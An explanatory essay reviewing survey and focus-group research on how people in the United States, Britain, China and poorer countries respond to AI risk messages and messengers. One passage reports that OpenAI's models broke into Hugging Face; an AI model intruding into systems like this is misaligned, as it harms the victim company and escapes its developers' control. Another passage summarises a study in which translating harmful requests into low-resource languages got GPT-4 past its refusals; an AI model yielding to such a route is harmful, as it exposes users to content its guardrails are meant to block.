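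In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans for an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, policing and education, others read one on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the risk article lowered it by 0.67. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no clear effect on that support.

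The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't remove equally hasty people from the control group, which had no article to read. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, and the gap in support for development between their readers was 0.91 points. Readers of the risk article also became more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. A scientist who warns about AI may therefore lower her listeners' opinion of science in general.

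What a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Critics have long objected to phrases like "digital minds" because such phrases may make machines sound more capable and their makers less responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. For example, half the readers read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Of the 900 participants, 815 passed a reading test.

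The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who was to blame for harm and whether humans might lose control. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no meaningful difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect could still build up over years of news coverage. But a German experiment with 862 people found that machine-like wording in an article increased trust in AI, so the findings may depend on what researchers ask.

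Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles that openly warned of catastrophe. After reading them, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive. The researchers calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the articles had changed views as if they hadn't. The readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, which is a problem for campaigners who want more testing. But the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. It wasn't clear whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

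Researchers have also tried explaining AI more plainly. In a pilot survey of 250 people for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), two short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data made people less likely to think of it as conscious. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social problems, then tested metaphors, values and other frames in three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. One metaphor compared AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder, and another compared it to a rigged game.

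The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This advice may suit a campaign about biased hiring software. It is weaker for someone warning of catastrophe in 2026, because the survey messages were about bias and the last survey ended in March 2023. A listener who already suspects a company's motives may also find a speaker who never mentions those motives evasive.

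A long argument about extinction can persuade at least some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book event in March of that year. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had co-written a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

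Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may have already known the counterarguments, though two people are too few to support a conclusion. The comparison also leaves out half of the roughly 180 people in the room, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the study's two authors was the speaker. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from Trippenbach's ranking that nobody will listen to an argument about extinction, since this audience spent an hour on the subject and survey respondents spend only a few seconds on a sentence.

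### Famous words without the names

Researchers have to vary a statement and its speaker separately to learn which one people object to. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) varied only the statements. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans included quotations from five public figures, with the names removed.

| Author of the quotation (hidden) | Main point | Agreed | Disagreed |
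|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must use moral judgment | 60% | not reported |
| Josh Hawley | AI serves a rich elite against working people | 44% | not reported |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America must remove red tape and win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

The pope's statement, which asked developers to build systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", was the most popular of the five. Americans evidently don't reject purely ethical language when they aren't told who said it. But this statement is hard to disagree with because it names no law, cost or company, whereas Sacks's statement takes a side in a political fight.

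The survey did not test the same quotations with the speakers' names attached. With names, Altman's words might lose support, and the pope's might gain it among Catholics and lose it among others. Toscano and Stone published the survey through the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. They tried to word the questions neutrally, but some respondents accused them of favoring the AI industry.

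### Three founders and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the best-known attempt to use AI founders as messengers. The firm held two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants rated a script in favor of AI safety rules. The firm also tested a script praising AI, but participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy.

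In July, the argument in the safety script was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Engagious then replaced the three men in the script with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

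Most of the August participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives, who stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible scaremongering. People brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm had expected to win people's confidence by starting with their present worries before moving on to catastrophe, and hadn't expected to need a real case.

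The final script moved in four steps:

1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face break-in, as a sign of what was coming.
3. Future dangers, from people using AI to cause catastrophe or gain control over others to AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

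Engagious changed the speaker and the evidence at the same time, so its results are not enough to conclude that conservatives distrust the founders or that campaigners should stop using them as messengers. The table uses invented figures for the share of conservatives who find the danger plausible.

| | Founders' warnings included | Founders' warnings left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the break-in** | 30% (July) | not tested |
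| **With the break-in** | not tested | 50% (August) |

The two tested versions can't show whether the figure rose to 50% because the founders' names were removed, because the break-in was added, or both. If the names put conservatives off, deleting them might have been enough. If they made no difference, the break-in caused the whole increase and would have done so even with the names left in.

Other things changed as well. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed skeptics. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The public had seen several more weeks of AI news. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, but more details came out between the rounds. If Engagious recruited new participants in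 August, they may also have been easier to persuade.

Dislike of the founders may not explain the July result. Navigator's October poll found Musk popular with Republicans, so his name should have helped with conservatives and hurt with liberals, but in the focus groups the script that used his name did better with liberals. Conservatives may have objected to being asked to accept a danger because important people said so. However, the script named all three men, and some conservatives who like Musk may dislike the other two.

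Believing a report of an actual incident requires less trust in anybody's motives than believing a prediction. A listener who thinks Altman exaggerates to sell his products can discount his prediction, but other people can investigate the break-in. The victim was a separate company, which reported the attack before OpenAI admitted its part. OpenAI also had little to gain from the embarrassment, although someone determined to see marketing could say the story makes its models look formidable.

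Campaigners can fairly cite the break-in, because it is real and bears directly on whether companies can control their systems. But it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, and a script that moves straight from the break-in to that claim may leave listeners thinking that it does. An honest script would include Booth's point that the immediate damage was limited. Engagious didn't report whether its script included this point, or whether including it would have weakened the effect.

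Campaigners might not need to prove the danger of catastrophe. In the July round, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Someone who wants an incident-reporting law could therefore argue for it without appealing to catastrophe and avoid much of the suspicion.

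Engagious didn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. It called the opposing arguments weak, but it chose the script that contained them, and the industry's own consultants might have written stronger ones. The dial tests are useful for finding messages to try with conservatives, but they are poor evidence of how many would be persuaded.

### Scientists and journalists

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the messenger separately from the message, which Engagious did not do. The economists randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either no text or a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The positive texts described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the negative ones described how much energy AI uses. Participants then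 rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. Those who read no text gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the rating.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while the messenger moved it by 2 at most. The researchers measured many outcomes, including support for regulation and subsidies, but the messenger made a significant difference to only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With so many outcomes measured, that one difference could easily be due to chance.

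This result is compatible with the idea that founders make poor messengers. Neither messenger in the experiment was selling AI or running for office, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions depended on scientists. People may pay little attention to who is speaking until they see a reason for suspicion, and the experiment gave them none. Brodeur and colleagues also found that the texts changed views on regulation much less than beliefs about the environment. The negative texts raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of about 42.

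What a speaker says about herself might matter more than her job title. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), published in *Science Communication*, examined how Americans reacted when a medical scientist explained the values that led her to develop an AI technology. As its title indicates, this approach can increase trust. It might work less well for a founder, who would still own shares in her company. AI scientists could benefit from it, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that public views of them didn't significantly improve between 2024 and 2025.

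### From liking a message to acting on it

None of these experiments shows that a message changed what people did. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but did not require them to do anything, such as sign a petition. Toscano and Stone went slightly further. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI and asked people how this would affect their vote, though they advise taking the answers "with a grain of salt". People often tell pollsters that an issue would change their vote, then vote as they always have.

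Trippenbach and colleagues report that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 extinction statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This search behavior supports their view that a concrete harm gets more attention than a warning. It doesn't show how long the attention lasts or whether it leads to support for any particular law, and a lawsuit by grieving parents is very different from a campaign message.

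Several of the groups doing this research also want a message they can use. Effective altruists want to know what to call their movement, and safety campaigners want a script that works with conservatives. This doesn't mean they falsified anything, and Rethink Priorities published results that were unwelcome to longtermists. But sponsors decide which messages to test, and they tend to stop once they find one that works, without asking how it affects the speaker's reputation later.

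That omission matters because message testing can look like manipulation. A skeptical conservative who read Engagious's summary would learn that professionals had measured which words made people like him accept regulation. Testing isn't wrong if every version is accurate and the speaker believes it, just as it isn't wrong for a teacher to find out which explanation her students understand. By Klenk's standard, it becomes manipulative when the tester chooses a message without caring whether it gives people good reasons. The audience sees only the chosen message, so it can't tell which kind of testing produced it.

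Almost none of the tests asked participants whether they felt manipulated. The Hou experiment measured beliefs about AI, and the IZA economists measured beliefs and policy preferences. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment on political campaigning in the United States and Britain, came closer by measuring whether people would avoid a campaign in future and whether they penalized the source. A warning about AI could convince people of the danger but leave them unwilling to listen to the speaker again, and a test that measured only beliefs and policy preferences would not detect this.

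### How to test for a feeling of manipulation

A better experiment would keep the warning the same and vary only the speaker and the evidence. Half the participants would hear the warning from the founder of an AI company, and half from a professor with no money in AI. Within each half, some would hear only the warning, and others would also get an account of a real incident. That would fill all four cells of the Engagious table. The speakers should be invented so that opinions of Musk don't affect the result.

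To test the effect of openness, the founder would tell a random subset of her listeners that her company could gain from the warning. Her admission might make her seem honest, or it might remind people of a motive they hadn't considered.

Afterwards, researchers would first ask an open question, such as "Why do you think the speaker said this?", because starting with a question about manipulation would suggest the idea to participants. They would then ask separately how likely the danger is, whether the speaker believes in it, whether she gains from the warning, whether she was trying to steer the listener for a hidden purpose, and whether the listener would trust her on another subject. To measure behavior, they could invite participants to send a real message to their representative. They would repeat the questions a month later, since Hovland and Weiss found that people can forget where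 a claim came from and start to accept it.

The experiment should also test whether people's suspicions are accurate. Some participants would get a full account of the incident, including the fact that the damage was limited. Others would get a misleading account that left this out, which the researchers would correct at the end. If participants felt equally manipulated by both accounts when the founder gave them, and by neither when the professor did, they would be reacting to the speaker and failing to detect the deception.

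Such an experiment would need far more people than a focus group. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* between two equal halves of the sample, such as the shares who feel manipulated by the founder and by the professor. If those shares are near 50%, the total number of participants should be about:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d²

Researchers would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. But Engagious's result raises the harder question of whether changing the messenger affects conservatives more than liberals. To detect a 5-point gap between those two effects, researchers would need four times as many people, or about 12,500, split evenly between the two groups.

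The answers would help campaigners decide whether to change the messenger or the evidence. If conservatives believed the professor but not the founder when both gave the same evidence, campaigners should look for other messengers. If conservatives doubted both until they heard about the incident, replacing the founder would achieve little, and campaigners would do better to bring evidence people can check.

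## How the language is received outside the United States

Most of these experiments used Americans, so they can't show whether people elsewhere share these suspicions. The belief that technology companies will take the profits and leave others with the harm is also very common in Britain. The charge that "safety" means progressive censorship is made mainly in American politics. People in China and many poorer countries also suspect that the countries leading in AI are using safety to stay ahead, which few Americans have reason to suspect.

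### Worry and dislike in Britain

In December 2025, the polling company YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, so many were already worried before the warnings of September 2026. Quinnipiac found almost the same figure in the United States nine months later, after those warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a further rise after a week of warnings about the technology's risks.

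Many Britons also dislike AI companies and their products. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five "aren't fans" of the AI giants. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI if they could, rising to 55% of those aged 18 to 24. That age group also uses AI most, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result.

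Many Britons believe an AI founder's warning about jobs and also expect companies like his to profit. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026) reported that 56% agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It also reported that 65% expected the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% held both views.

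None of this shows how many Britons think the warnings are a sales pitch. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask people how AI would affect the country, one man who doubted that AI would be as useful as promised complained of "a lot of vested interests and hype", but he didn't mention warnings of danger.

In Britain, the censorship charge is mostly about social media. Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, promised in July 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it called a threat to free speech. The law makes websites check users' ages before showing them pornography and other harmful material. In a YouGov poll taken days after the checks began, about seven in ten Britons supported them.

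### The billionaire question

The UK Compass study, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, looked for arguments that would appeal to supporters of both Reform and the left-wing Green Party, the two parties gaining most from Labour's decline. It reports that the only argument to appeal to both groups was that AI regulation would limit the power of technology billionaires. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth.

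| Party respondents would vote for | Chose supporting business | Chose reining in billionaires | Lead for reining in (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 34% | 55% | +21 |
| Green | 6% | 90% | +84 |
| Conservative | 49% | 47% | −2 |
| Labour | 31% | 62% | +31 |

The question, as quoted in the study, doesn't mention AI. The answers show that most Reform voters dislike billionaires' power, but not that describing an AI law as a limit on that power would lead them to support it. To test that, researchers would have to describe the same law to some people as a limit on billionaires and to others in plainer terms.

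The claim that no other argument joined the two groups is also doubtful. Among Alarmed Populists, one of the study's six types of people, 25% would vote Reform and 28% Green, and at least 94% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Even if everyone who disagreed was a Reform voter, at least three-quarters of the Reform voters in this group would still have wanted stronger laws. A plain demand for safety therefore united both parties' voters, at least within this group.

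Two research firms, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, ran the study. YouGov collected answers from 2,911 adults in November and December 2025, and the firms held five focus groups the following April. The sample is large and the firms describe their methods in detail, but they also advise politicians, campaigners and funders on what to say. They recommend saving the phrase "US tech billionaires" for when a campaign needs to turn mild agreement into active support. As with messages about jobs and children, a campaigner can use the phrase honestly only if billionaires' power is one of her own reasons for campaigning.

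Every respondent also rated five recorded messages in a dial test, so the test had far more participants than an ordinary focus group. A message about preventing "runaway risks" from AI scored lowest, though its final score of 66 out of 100 was still on the favorable side of 50. One woman in a focus group called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic over computers in the year 2000. People rated the runaway-risks message more highly after they had time to think about it. The best-liked message demanded that AI companies ask permission and pay before using people's creative work. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on Americans, extinction also ranked last, so this reaction, at least, isn't limited to one country.

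Some Britons distrust AI companies for being American, a reason few Americans would share. In one study, favorable views of "AI technology companies" trailed unfavorable views by 24 percentage points, and the gap was 33 points for "US AI technology companies." The study also randomly assigned people to read about dependence on America, dependence on China, or neither. It reported that the American version raised support for protective policies by 10 percentage points and the Chinese version by only 2. When an American founder tells a British audience that his company should lead because it is the careful one, some listeners will object that it is American.

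Many people in Britain don't trust their own government to protect them either. In the Compass study, 85% wanted stronger laws, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. A health service clinician said Labour's position "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating", a form of the regulatory capture charge in which industry influence leads to weak rules. In a separate survey by the consulting firm EY (2026), 43% of British respondents trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted governments to do so. 54% had no opinion of the AI Security Institute, so few voters probably noticed when the government changed its name.

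### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would ordinarily have the same Chinese name. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean keeping a model under human control, preventing hackers from stealing it, or stopping a chatbot from criticizing the Communist Party.

In China, official policy openly includes censorship in *anquan*, the word used for AI safety. American conservatives who call AI safety a cover for censorship are usually exaggerating, but a Chinese technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 *anquan* risks for public chatbots, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95%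 of them. It must also answer nearly all of a second set, so that it doesn't refuse everything political.

*Anquan* is also the word for "security" in "national security", the reason Washington gives for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese scholars of international relations use the term *fan anquanhua*, roughly "pan-securitization", for treating ordinary trade and technology as a security threat, and they apply it to American chip controls. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, the United States tightened those controls. The next day China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development.

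American AI companies have given China reasons for suspicion. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, partly by limiting their adversaries' access to chips. His reason, a fear of what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, is sincere and respectable. But a Chinese reader who hears him also call for a worldwide slowdown can reasonably ask whether the slowdown would preserve the American lead. A Chinese commentator and some of Amodei's American critics have raised much the same doubt.

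Many Chinese experts support safety work all the same. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The Chinese government said in its October 2023 initiative that AI must always remain under human control.

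China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development first. At its presentation in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, complained that worsening relations with the United States were hindering cooperation on AI's risks. This suggests that Chinese objections are mainly to who sets the limits on AI and whom they bind, and much less to the idea that AI is dangerous.

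### Six sources for the same risk

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds viewing a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, or popular science influencers. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", which made 12 versions. Participants rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

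The design could show whether a warning from an AI company is less credible than the same warning from a scientist, and whether it makes people trust AI less. Each source had only about 106 readers, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sources, the experiment would need the true gap to be about:

2.8 × √(2/106) ≈ 0.38 standard deviations

That is a fairly large gap for a single post, so the experiment could easily miss a modest effect of the source. Readers may also doubt a company's post because they think it is mistaken, so low credibility doesn't necessarily mean they think the company is insincere.

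### Access and harm in poorer countries

People in poorer countries have two complaints about AI safety that seem to conflict. One is that rich countries' fears delay technology that poorer countries need. The other is that rich countries' safety work overlooks harms to workers and users in poorer countries.

The first complaint is easiest to understand in medicine. Suppose a specialist detects 95% of cases of a disease and an AI tool detects 85%. A rule that an AI must be at least as good as a specialist would keep the tool off the market. That rule makes sense in a rich country where everyone sees a specialist. But in a poorer country where only 20% of patients see one, specialists detect only 19% of cases (0.2 × 95%), and the rule blocks a tool that could detect 85%. The argument depends on the tool working as well in the poorer country as it did in tests, which is far from certain if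 its developers trained it on patients and equipment elsewhere.

Restrictions on hardware have caused similar resentment. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India and Brazil, could buy, while exempting about 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. The rule was meant to protect national security, but it would have affected someone in São Paulo who wanted to train a model in the same way if Washington had justified it on safety grounds.

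The best-known example of the second complaint comes from Kenya. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that workers at an outsourcing firm there had earned less than $2 an hour labeling text for OpenAI. They read graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material from ChatGPT's users. Some said the work had traumatized them. The filter was real safety work, and it mostly benefited people far from Kenya.

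Users may also get weaker protection if they don't speak a major language. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4 a set of 520 harmful requests. It complied with less than 1% of them in English. When the researchers translated the requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and two other languages with little training data, it complied with 79% in at least one of the four. Later models may do better, but a company that tests its guardrails mainly in English doesn't know how well they work in other languages.

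The same person can make both complaints. A Kenyan nurse might want an AI tool sooner and also want its maker to test it in Swahili and pay its workers properly. In both cases, she would be objecting that other people had decided which risks counted. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none of seven major international efforts to govern AI, while only seven countries had taken part in all of them.

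### From "safety" to "impact"

The changing names of the international AI summits show how governments responded to such complaints.

| Place and date | Name | What the hosts emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest |
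| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, Planet and Progress" |

Before the first AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak warned that people could lose control of AI completely, though he said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published that week, found that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Britain's Trades Union Congress urged Sunak not to forget the "here and now" threats to people's work.

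At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron promoted French investment and promised simpler rules. Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, said governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". His government then presented the New Delhi meeting as the first in the series to be held in the Global South. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it hadn't dealt seriously enough with the risks.

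The summits' names are weak evidence that the public had turned against the word "safety", because governments choose them partly to attract guests and investors. Safety also stayed on the agenda in New Delhi, where "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as skills and economic growth. A campaigner for limits on advanced models could fairly call that a demotion, while an Indian official could answer that the earlier agenda had reflected the priorities of countries that already had those models.

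### Why trust is hard to compare

People in emerging economies report more trust in AI than people in rich countries do. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The figures were 79% in Nigeria and 76% in India, but 42% in Britain and 41% in the United States. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman later that year found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and also found that people in China and India were often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons.

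Some of the gap probably arises because online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly younger, educated people in cities. If 40% of a country is online and 80% of those people trust AI, but only 45% of everyone else does, an online survey would report 80% trust when the national figure is 59%.

People in authoritarian countries may also hide their opinions. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. In a study of China published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that support for the Communist Party was close to 100% when they asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

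Answering a question about AI honestly is less dangerous, although AI is a Chinese government priority and some people may treat the question as a test of loyalty. Even if the same caution had inflated Edelman's Chinese figure by 50 points, the corrected figure would be 37%, still slightly above the American one. So the difference between the two countries is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is.

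People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents reported more than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years. The researchers also had everyone rate several imaginary citizens on the same scale. Many Chinese respondents rated themselves below an imaginary citizen who had no say, and once the researchers adjusted for this, Mexico ranked above China. Surveys about AI could use the same method by asking people to rate an invented company that hides a known fault.

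"Trust in AI" also means different things in different surveys. The Melbourne study asked about AI systems, while the polling firm Morning Consult asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing", according to *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026). A person in Lagos may trust a chatbot to help with her homework without trusting the American company that made it. Her answers to these questions wouldn't show whether she thinks the company's warnings are sincere, so high trust in AI abroad doesn't show that people there would believe a founder's warnings about it.
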